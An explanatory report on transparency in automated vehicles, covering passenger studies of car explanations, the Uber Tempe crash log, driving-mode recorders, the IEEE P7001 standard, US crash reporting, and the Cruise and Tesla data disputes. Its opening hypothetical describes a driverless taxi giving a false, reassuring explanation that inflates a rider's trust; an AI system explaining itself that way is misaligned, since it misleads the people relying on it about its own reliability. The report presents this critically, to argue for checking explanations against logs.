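Suppose a driverless taxi deals properly with cyclists at dusk in 80 of 100 encounters, and in the rest brakes late or brakes for nothing. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A regular rider believes it gets 90 right. One evening it stops hard for a shadow while she is reading, and a calm voice announces, "I stopped for a cyclist who turned across our lane." She is impressed that it saw the cyclist before she did, and now believes that it gets 97 right. The gap between her belief and the car's performance has widened:

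before: |90 − 80| = 10

after the false explanation: |97 − 80| = 17

If the car had told her that it had mistaken a shadow for a cyclist, she might have lowered her estimate to 83, leaving a gap of only 3. But a researcher who measured only trust would count the false explanation as a success because it raised her trust by seven points, and the true one as a failure because it lowered her trust by seven. The rider might also act on her mistake and take the taxi on a wet evening instead of the train.

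The gap between one rider's belief and the truth isn't enough to judge an explanation. If the taxi had handled 99 of 100 cyclists properly, the same false sentence would have brought her closer to the truth, but only by luck, because it would have impressed her just as much in a much worse car. A better test would use at least two cars of different quality and check whether the explanations helped people tell the cars apart.

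The simulator experiments could not detect the most dangerous kind of explanation, one that makes people trust a bad car. Their results cover only good driving, which isolates the effect of the explanation. Du's car always responded reasonably, and Omeiza's obeyed the rules and avoided collisions even when it misidentified half of what it described. Kaufman and colleagues removed three situations from their analysis because the simulated car had driven imperfectly, for instance by exceeding the speed limit.

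There is some evidence that people adjust their trust sensibly when they can see a car's limits. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* describes work by Ayoub and colleagues (2021), in which drivers quickly calibrated their trust once the car clearly showed what it couldn't do. The review also covers a study in which drivers trained to use an automated system reacted faster in emergencies and had better calibrated trust than untrained ones. Omeiza and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing the car's uncertainty as an animated heartbeat also helped operators calibrate their trust. These studies involve people who may have to take over. A taxi passenger has fewer options once the ride begins, so information about the car's limits would be most useful to her before she gets in.

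### Riders on real roads

Participants know that a simulated crash can't hurt them. The rides last minutes, while a regular passenger may form an opinion over months. Researchers also write a suitable message for every event in advance, but a real car may not have one.

Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, tested a display in an automated shuttle in real traffic in Germany. Thirty-six people each rode for about eight minutes through a 30 km/h zone, half of them with a screen that visualised the driving data. Those with the screen found the shuttle easier to use, enjoyed the ride more and felt more in control. Ratings for transparency, trust and perceived safety did not differ significantly between the two groups.

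Schneider and colleagues conclude that the display improved people's understanding of the shuttle's actions, but the ratings are clearer evidence that it made the ride more pleasant. With only 18 people in each group, a moderate effect on trust could easily have gone undetected. German law also required a safety operator on board, so passengers with no screen still had a human to rely on.

Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, studied paying passengers of driverless taxis in China. They interviewed 18 people aged 19 to 29, who had taken from one ride to more than 100, and took 22 rides themselves. They ran no experiment, but their interviews show how little a commercial service may explain. One regular passenger had heard the car announce that traffic was "a bit complex", apparently always in the same words. Another complained that when the car braked hard,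 it gave no reason in speech or text.

Other passengers did get information but couldn't do much with it. One sat in a robotaxi that had met another at a turn, and neither moved for 10 or 20 minutes while the screen kept showing that there was a car ahead. This was true, but it didn't explain why the two cars couldn't get past each other or how long the wait would last. Another passenger saw the words "sensor lost" on the dashboard and didn't know whether to worry. During one of the researchers' own rides, the car drove so slowly that the researcher panicked and called customer service. A remote safety driver stopped the car, but nobody explained what had happened.

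Most of the passengers wanted explanations for unusual events such as emergency braking or a long stop, though one also wanted them for lane changes. This agrees with earlier research in the Tekkesinoglu review, *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, which found more demand for explanations in near-crashes than in ordinary driving. It also fits Hamid and colleagues' finding that people dislike constant commentary. Some passengers wanted to know more than the cause of a stop. One wanted to know how many minutes it would last, and another wanted the car to offer a different route.

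Their trust came largely from other sources. Some trusted the taxis because many rides had gone smoothly, or because they had heard of no accidents. Others assumed that the government wouldn't allow an unsafe car on the road. Experience is a fairly good reason for trust, although even after 100 uneventful rides a passenger knows little about a fault that appears once in a million. Hearing of no accidents is a good reason only if companies report them. Deng and He recruited only people who had recently used a robotaxi, so their study left out anyone who distrusted the cars too much to try one.

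Blind passengers may depend on explanations more than anyone else. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and low-vision people describe trusting drivers and strangers every day. One said a taxi whose driver they couldn't see "might as well be driverless". Another expected to build confidence gradually and wanted the car to keep passengers informed. A screen like the one in the German shuttle would be little use to someone who can't see it. Spoken explanations would help, but a blind passenger can't check them by looking at the road, so a fluent but false explanation would be especially hard to catch.

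### People outside the car

Some designers have proposed external displays, such as a symbol or a strip of light, to show pedestrians that the car is yielding. Mercedes-Benz has tested turquoise lamps that light up while its automated system is driving.

Research on trust suggests that people outside the car pay a good deal of attention to its movement and the rules of the road. According to *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, pedestrians generally trusted automated cars more at crossings with traffic lights, and their trust also depended on how aggressively the car drove. Cyclists' trust depended most on the car's speed and distance. These results suggest that a display would add little when a car is visibly slowing at a red light, though they don't measure a display's effect. A display might help more in a car park or a narrow street, where people often settle who goes first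 with a glance or a wave.

Passengers in China noticed that some of this communication was missing. One told Deng and He that robotaxis don't flash their headlights in thanks or sound the horn briefly before a blind bend, as human drivers do. Another thought that the car could detect a pedestrian but couldn't judge whether the person wanted to cross. An external display wouldn't fix the second problem, because the car has to predict what the pedestrian will do before it can give a useful signal.

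Displays can also lead people to trust the car too much. A lamp that shows only that software is driving may lead people to step out because they assume that automated cars always stop. A signal that the car is yielding is riskier still if several people can see it, since the car may have detected only one of them. If the car in the Molly case had signalled that it was yielding to an adult farther along the road, the girl might have thought the signal was meant for her. A trial of such a display should therefore include cars that don't stop, and measure how often people wait as well as how quickly they cross. For safety, researchers would have to test the cars that don't stop in a simulator.

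## Recorders and a standard for transparency, 2018 to 2022

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system, and it had been driving itself for 19 minutes. One Uber employee, in the driver's seat, was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

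The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually complete account of how a car's software handled a person in its path. The investigators could reconstruct the last six seconds before the collision to a tenth of a second because Uber's engineers had built the car to record nearly everything for their own use.

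### The last six seconds

Uber's car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classed each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and usually gave it a goal based on its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along that lane. To predict an object's path, the software combined this goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its previous locations. An "other" object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

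Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. The table shows how the software classified Herzberg, who was crossing from the car's left.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | standing still |
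| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | standing still after each change, otherwise along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The car detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres away and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily sideways. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency.

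Uber had limited the car's automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. At 19.3 metres per second (about 70 km/h), the distance needed to stop was at least

d = v² / 2a = 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

where v is the speed and a the braking limit. The logged speeds imply that the car had only about 22 metres left. A further limit, on how quickly the braking could build up, would have made the stopping distance longer still.

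The software then kept the car from braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and had added it because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the pause began. When it ended, the car still couldn't avoid the collision within its limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

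### What the investigators could and couldn't explain

The investigators could follow this chain of events because Uber's system was modular and logged the class, the predicted path and the planned manoeuvre separately. They could therefore trace much of the failure to the connection between perception and prediction. Misclassifying an object at night is an ordinary error, but the rule about tracking history turned repeated misclassifications into repeated bad predictions.

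Engineers had written that rule, so they could change it. Uber's later software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also phased out action suppression and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). This is encouraging, but it is Uber's own result for a crash whose details the company already knew.

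Even with this log, it is unclear why the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle. The NTSB report attributes the failure to a design that did not account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. However, it also says that the software could identify such pedestrians but assigned them no goal. The missing goal explains the bad predictions better than it explains the wrong classification. Someone would have had to study the classifier itself to find out why it chose "vehicle".

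The investigators also depended on Uber for the evidence. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, the company provided a summary of the data and, when asked, a playback from which investigators built the timeline. The group for this part of the inquiry consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and an adviser from Volvo. The NTSB compared Uber's data on the car's motion with data from Volvo's own modules, and the two agreed. But Volvo's modules did not record how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so investigators had no second record to check Uber's classification entries against. There is no sign that Uber altered those entries, which reflected badly on the company.

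Investigators needed sources other than the driving log to explain what the operator and the company had done. The operator said that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no such activity. A camera inside the car showed her looking down until about a second before impact, and records from a video service showed that she had been streaming a television programme. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown operators using their phones.

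Recordings can also be misleading. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour as the crash could see considerably better than the forward video shows. They concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The video alone might suggest that no driver could have seen Herzberg in time, because she appears in it only about two seconds before impact.

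The NTSB's findings can't determine who pays, either. The agency doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. A court can hear evidence about the same log but must reach its own conclusions.

### Crash recorders and driving-mode recorders

Uber's log was a development tool. Ordinary cars have a much more limited device, the event data recorder, which records data such as speed, braking and air-bag deployment for a few seconds around a collision. The modules Volvo had fitted in the Tempe car each covered between 8 and 15 seconds.

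These recorders mainly serve research into crashes and injuries. The rules published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time from the recorded data. This protects privacy, but it means investigators must use other evidence to connect a recording to a particular crash.

A recorder triggered only by sudden deceleration may also miss a collision with a pedestrian. Volvo's air-bag system counted a loss of about 11 km/h within one second as sudden deceleration. The car that hit Herzberg lost only about 3 km/h in the 0.7 seconds between the impact and the operator's braking. The car in the Molly case could likewise slow too little to trigger a recorder.

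Once a car can drive itself for part of a journey, investigators also need to know whether the person or the system was driving. A driving-mode recorder, which the regulations call a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), stores this information. UN Regulation 157, which covers level 3 automated lane-keeping systems, made the recorder part of international rules. The treaty record of the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, which came into force in January 2021.

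The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) defines the recorder's task as making it possible to determine the interactions between the system and the human driver. Its entries therefore concern moments such as these:

- the driver switches the system on or off, or overrides it by using the controls;
- the system issues a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over;
- the driver doesn't respond, and the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as coming to a stop;
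- the car begins an emergency manoeuvre to avoid or soften a collision.

These entries have a date and time, unlike those in a conventional crash recorder, so an investigator can compare them with phone records or an emergency call. The comparison might show that the car requested help while the driver was on the phone. The regulation first covered speeds only up to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised this limit to 130 km/h. They also added provisions on lane changes and data collection, according to *UN R157* (2022), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

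Manufacturers have to meet the regulation before an authority approves a type of vehicle. National law largely determines whether the police, an insurer, the driver or an injured pedestrian may read the record after a crash.

Such a record would have explained little about the Tempe crash. It would have shown that the system had been on for 19 minutes, that it sounded an alert, and that the operator took over just before impact. A careless reader could conclude that a human was driving when the car hit Herzberg, which would be badly misleading because the operator had been in control for only 0.02 seconds.

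A basic driving-mode record can't show whether the car detected a person, how it classified them, where it predicted they would go, or why it braked late. It also can't show whether the human had a fair chance to take over, or whether the manufacturer had seen the same fault before. Such a narrow record suits the lane-keeping systems covered by the original regulation better than it would suit a city taxi, because those systems may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned.

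The experts who worked on these recorders had hoped they would do more. *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021), a set of slides by a co-chair of the UN working group, describes a function that would record enough to establish the cause of any crash, along with the status of the system and the driver. The group later settled on monitoring overall safety and identifying when the system was in control. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the group accepted that people could use the data to decide liability but said this was not the main purpose.

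GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* closes part of the gap. It describes recorders that log when a system leaves the conditions it was designed for and save a continuous series of data, including some sensor information, around events such as collisions. The UN forum for vehicle regulations endorsed this newer guidance in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). The experts then moved it into annexes of a planned regulation for automated driving in general. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they still had two items to resolve before the June 2026 meetings, and that Sweden asked whether they would also update the recorder rules in Regulation 157.

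In Britain, *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) advised on which data the next recorders should hold to monitor safety and investigate incidents. These recorders should be more useful after a crash, but only if the sensor data show what the car failed to detect as well as what it detected.

### A standard with levels

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, who studies responsible technology, proposed that every robot have an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store what the robot sensed and relevant information about its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot had caused an accident.

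The idea went into a broader standard from the IEEE, an international association of engineers. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which applies to all autonomous systems, from chatbots to cars. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and presented in a form the stakeholder can understand. Like the Rio catalogue, the standard places explainability under transparency, as the part that non-experts can use.

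The standard covers five groups of people separately:

- users, such as the riders in a taxi;
- the general public and bystanders;
- the agencies that certify a system as safe;
- accident investigators;
- lawyers and expert witnesses.

The standard has a separate scale for each group, from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5, the highest achievable level. The table gives the levels for users and investigators, taken from the shortened version for robots that Winfield and colleagues published.

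| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | a device that records the surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | the manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs |
| 3 | a function that answers "why did you just do that?" | the log also covers high-level decisions and follows an open or industry standard |
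| 4 | a function that answers "what would you do if …?" | the log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | not defined | tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Each level describes something that an assessor can find present or absent. Winfield and colleagues regarded defining such levels as the main difficulty in writing the standard, because transparency can't be measured the way energy consumption can. Assessors can settle whether a robot has a function that answers "why" questions much more quickly than they can settle whether it is understandable enough.

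The working group meant level 1 to be something that well-designed systems already had or could easily add. Higher levels go beyond normal practice, and some depended on research still in progress. The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot can't reach level 4 without meeting levels 1 to 3, but the levels for users aren't cumulative, so a manufacturer can offer a "why" function without a simulation.

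The levels for lawyers cover documentation of how the developer manages quality and ethics, which no recorder in the car can provide. For the example of a hospital robot vacuum cleaner, Winfield and colleagues list certified quality management at level 1, an ethical risk assessment at level 2, procedures for ethical governance at level 3 and complete audit trails of all these at level 4. In the Tempe case, such documents would have been relevant to the NTSB's criticism of Uber's safety culture.

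### Scoring a driverless taxi

The maker of a hypothetical driverless taxi wants to know how it would score for transparency to riders, investigators and the public. The app explains how the taxi behaves at crossings, in heavy rain and near ambulances. Riders can press a button marked "Why?" to hear the reason for the last manoeuvre. The taxi records video in all directions and keeps a time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands, movements, decisions and the reasons for them. The company gives investigators a program for viewing the log.

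| Group | Levels met | What the taxi lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Riders | 1 and 3 | a simulation (level 2) and answers to "what if" questions (level 4) |
| Investigators | 1 and 2 | a log in an open or industry format (level 3) |
| The public | 1 | a public account of what the company stores about passers-by (level 2) |

The taxi reaches only level 2 for investigators because the company uses its own file format, and level 3 requires a standard one. The result looks harsh because the taxi already logs reasons and comes with a viewing program, the features added at levels 4 and 5, but these don't count unless it meets level 3. Switching to a standard format would raise it straight to level 5. Uber's log supported a detailed reconstruction of a fatal crash, but if Uber used its own format, the log would also have scored no higher than 2.

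For the public, level 1 requires that people can recognise an autonomous system as one. The taxi meets this with a large sensor dome and the word "driverless" on its doors. Level 2 concerns the data the system collects. The vacuum cleaner in Winfield and colleagues' example would show where its sensors were, and its manufacturer would publish what the machine stored and why. The taxi company publishes a privacy policy for riders but doesn't mention the people its cameras film on the pavement, so it fails level 2. Neither level would tell a pedestrian about to step off the kerb whether the taxi had seen her.

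The taxi passes level 3 for riders because its button produces an explanation. A false explanation would violate the standard's honesty requirement, but an assessor who only presses the button wouldn't notice. To check, the assessor has to compare the spoken explanation with the reasons in the investigators' log. Assessors should probably do this routinely, although the reasons in a log can also be wrong.

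These levels shouldn't be added up or averaged, because the same number means different things for different groups. Level 2 is a simulation for riders and a log for investigators. The standard also counts a system as compliant if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a taxi with only a manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to say only that a system complies, and want the levels for each group stated with the evidence for them.

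### Comparison with the transparency catalogue

Under the Rio catalogue, developers decide how well they have met each quality, and for whom. The IEEE standard starts with the people who need information. This makes pedestrians harder to overlook, because the assessment includes them even if they had no part in the design.

The main gain is that outsiders can check a claim. A developer who writes "Auditability is satisficed" is recording a judgement, and another developer may disagree. Whether the taxi keeps a time-stamped log is a matter of fact, and a city could require one for a licence. Assessors should agree more often on such questions, but Winfield and colleagues don't test this. They rated two fictional products themselves, the vacuum cleaner and a robot teddy bear.

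In exchange, the standard drops much of the catalogue, whose qualities include clarity, accuracy, completeness and being up to date. The levels mostly establish that a manual or log exists. A confusing 900-page manual could reach the same level as a good short one, unless the assessor rejects it as meaningless to users. A log with long gaps might also pass. De Albuquerque and colleagues' court software would do well on a test for time-stamped records, even though its log couldn't prove that a draw was fair.

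The levels also obscure conflicts between goals. A softgoal graph shows that a video recorder reduces privacy, but the IEEE scale counts the recorder only as a gain in transparency for investigators. Winfield and colleagues know that transparency can conflict with privacy and security, and they want companies to choose suitable levels through a separate ethical risk assessment. They also recommend asking why a higher level is unnecessary. The vacuum cleaner's manufacturer, for instance, rejects levels 4 and 5 for investigators because the machine has few behaviours and doesn't learn. Written reasons like this serve much the same purpose as the claims in a softgoal graph.

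A carmaker could reasonably use both methods. The graph is better for deciding what to record and who may see it, and the standard is better for showing an outsider that the company built what it promised.

### Use and criticism since publication

The IEEE published the final version, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), in March 2022. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents the standard as a way to assess existing systems or to specify the transparency of new ones. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, still cites the 2021 edition, along with Regulation 157. These citations show that researchers find the standard relevant, but a published assessment of a real taxi fleet would be better evidence that it works.

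*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) defines transparency in line with the standard but is more cautious about its value. It proposes a structured ethical argument for deploying a system, similar in form to a safety case, and doesn't treat transparency as a core ethical principle in its own right. It warns that inappropriate transparency can make a system less ethically acceptable and that openness can harm security. It also criticizes the common habit of using "transparency" to mean only the machine's transparency, which overlooks the human decisions behind the machine. The Tempe investigation supports this criticism, since Uber's decision to use a single operator was as important as much of the log's contents.

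The same work uses the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation to judge information. Roughly, a speaker should be truthful, relevant and clear, and say neither too little nor too much. An assessor would find these maxims harder to apply than a present-or-absent test, but they cover some of what the levels miss. The 900-page manual, for example, would fail on length and probably on clarity.

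Winfield and colleagues raised several objections to their own draft. They cited research in which explanations made people overconfident in a system. They couldn't always foresee why a group would want information, so it was hard to decide what to require. They disagreed about whether a plain log was enough or the system should also explain the log, since an explanation is the system's own interpretation and may introduce errors. They intended the standard as an umbrella for more precise versions, including one for autonomous vehicles.

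The working group had particular trouble with neural networks. Its members debated whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but still can't understand how it behaves. For a car like Uber's, level 4 for investigators could mean logging which predicted path made the planner act, but a learned driving system may have no comparable reason for its actions that could be logged. Winfield and colleagues argue that assessing such a system is still worthwhile, because a low score would at least make that gap public.

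## Duties to report and cases of withheld information, 2021 to 2026

The IEEE's transparency standard is voluntary for carmakers. Since June 2021, however, the safety regulator NHTSA has legally required companies that test or sell automated driving in the United States to report crashes. These reports regularly give the public facts about crashes but much less information about the software, and a company can still withhold the most important records. Two cases, involving a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco and a Tesla in Florida, show how this can happen even when the car has recorded the crash well.

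### The American crash-reporting order

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) first went to 108 companies, including carmakers, ride services and software firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA announced the order as a way to increase transparency and improve safety, but collecting the reports has the narrower legal purpose of finding defects that might require a recall.

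The order covers automated driving systems (levels 3 to 5) and level 2 systems, which require a human to watch the road. A company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any point between 30 seconds before the crash began and its end. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if it failed. This window keeps a company from leaving out a crash just because a human took the wheel at the last moment, as Uber's operator did in Tempe 0.02 seconds before impact.

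The reporting deadline starts when the company hears of the crash, whether from its own cars, a newspaper or a lawsuit, and the company can't wait until it has verified the facts. A robotaxi company monitors its fleet, so it will nearly always know of a crash. A carmaker whose customers' cars send back little data may never hear of many crashes, so it can report fewer than a competitor because it knows of fewer.

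NHTSA has amended the order three times. Originally, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update on the tenth day (Hogan Lovells, *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS*, 2021). The August 2021 amendment made no substantive changes. The next, in effect from May 2023, added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and considerably relaxed the reporting duty.

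| Event | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist | one day, with an update within ten | five days |
| An air bag deploys | five days | five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | five days | five days, but no report for level 2 |
| A lesser crash of an automated driving system | monthly, whatever the damage | monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
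| A month with no crashes | a report confirming this | no report |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives the agency's reasons for changing the reporting requirements. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet the one-day deadline, but NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Companies usually contacted the agency directly after a notable crash anyway. NHTSA also stopped asking several companies for separate reports on the same crash because the duplicates were sometimes confusing. It now estimates that companies will spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on the reports, 39% less than its previous estimate of 31,319.

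When a self-driving taxi brakes hard on a clear road, the company's duty to report depends on what happens to the van behind it. If the van hits the taxi and someone goes to hospital, the company must report the crash within five days. If the van only dents the bumper, the company includes the crash in its monthly reports, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. A crash in which the van swerves and knocks down a lamp post also counts, because the taxi's braking contributed to it. If the van stops in time, the company has nothing to report, no matter how often the taxi brakes this way.

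The public can read most of each report. A company may claim confidentiality for only three answers: the name of the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. It must justify the claim and mark the exact words in the narrative that it wants to protect. NHTSA rejects claims for any other answer because police reports and public crash databases already contain that kind of information.

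These three answers are the most informative about the software. Without them, a reader may learn that a car was going straight ahead when it hit a cyclist, but not which software was driving, whether it should have been driving there, or what it did beforehand. For years Tesla withheld the narratives in its reports, while Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, let the public read most of its own.

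A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The third amended order runs from 24 April 2025 until April 2028, unless NHTSA renews it.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the taxi pull over instead of staying where it was. The taxi dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

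Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how it had dealt with the authorities, and published the findings in January 2024. By the time Cruise briefed regulators the day after the crash, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. Those who briefed officials by video call didn't mention it because they planned to play the whole recording and rely on that to show what happened. The law firm found that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the end of the recording clearly.

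| Audience | What Cruise first provided | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | a shorter clip that ended before the dragging | the full story came out three weeks later |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | a video call on 3 October; the two sides disagreed about how much of the recording it included | the DMV received the full recording on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October |
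| California Public Utilities Commission | a call on 3 October that left out the dragging, and the recording on 19 October | a penalty of $112,500 in 2024 |
| NHTSA | a video call on 3 October, and written reports that omitted the dragging | a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024 |

Cruise said it had shown the DMV the complete recording. The DMV said the version it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it had learned of the second movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel largely accepted Cruise's account of what its employees had tried to show. It criticised poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that the evidence established intent to deceive them.

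Quinn Emanuel's report severely criticized Cruise's conduct, but the firm was working for Cruise, which is a reason for caution. A bad connection can explain what officials missed in a video during the calls, but Cruise's omissions from its written reports are harder to excuse. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

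These three financial penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that had cost General Motors billions. Losing the permits did much more damage. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to a collision. Its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

The Cruise case weakens one of NHTSA's reasons for relaxing the one-day deadline. Cruise contacted the agency promptly after a notable crash, as NHTSA says companies usually do, but left out the most important fact. Prompt contact is useful only if officials also get the complete recording. If they do, allowing four more days to write a report may do little harm.

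The crash report could have stated in one sentence that the taxi dragged the woman, but to learn why the taxi moved again, engineers had to study its records. They found that the software had misjudged the direction of the impact. Pulling over after a crash is usually a sensible way to clear the road, so a rule that only required the car to reach a safe place might have encouraged the same mistake.

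### Benavides v. Tesla

In the Florida case, the dispute over what the company had recorded lasted much longer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

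Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective. Tesla blamed the driver, and Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying before the trial that "this crash had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology." McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

They most wanted a file that Tesla calls a snapshot. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes what normally happens after a crash. The car's computer packages the relevant data, compresses it and sends it to Tesla, where the system unpacks the files and distributes them across its servers. Tesla can then produce an augmented video that shows what the car's systems detected, processed and commanded.

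The plaintiffs asked for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023. Tesla produced footage from the forward camera and some log data, but said it couldn't find the snapshot. It had searched by the identifiers of the car's computer and the trip, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had already produced all the log data it had.

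In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Both sides inspected them in October, and the plaintiffs' experts then recovered the complete snapshot. They also found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla admitted that it had held the data all along. The family had waited more than five years for it.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of trying to delete the file from its servers, of persuading a Highway Patrol investigator not to ask for it, and of later trying to overwrite the copy in the car. Tesla called its failure to find the file a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. It argued that its earlier statements weren't dishonest just because a different search might have succeeded. It also argued that the plaintiffs' experts had used unconventional methods to recover the data.

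Judge Beth Bloom ruled on 14 April 2025 that Tesla had been negligent, but found too little evidence that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything. She declined to punish Tesla by ruling against it on the whole case or on whether Autopilot was defective. The plaintiffs had the data by then, and the trial was three months away. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' reasonable costs for obtaining and evaluating the snapshot and the video, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

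The plaintiffs said that additional log data would help them prove that the car's radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet (107 metres) away. At 62 mph, or 27.7 metres per second, the car would have covered this distance in

t = 107 / 27.7 ≈ 3.9 seconds

which is long enough for a warning and some braking. But detecting a radar echo isn't the same as recognising an obstacle in the car's path, so the figure shows that the car had useful information, not that its software had understood it.

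Much of the trial concerned questions that couldn't be resolved with a snapshot. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored their attention better, designed the car to warn of or avoid such a collision, and given clearer warnings about Autopilot's limits. Before the trial, Judge Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective, as Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports.

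In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) says that the car gave McGee one audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before impact. These included a warning that cruise control would not brake because his foot was pressing the accelerator. Tesla considers his recklessness the sole cause of the crash.

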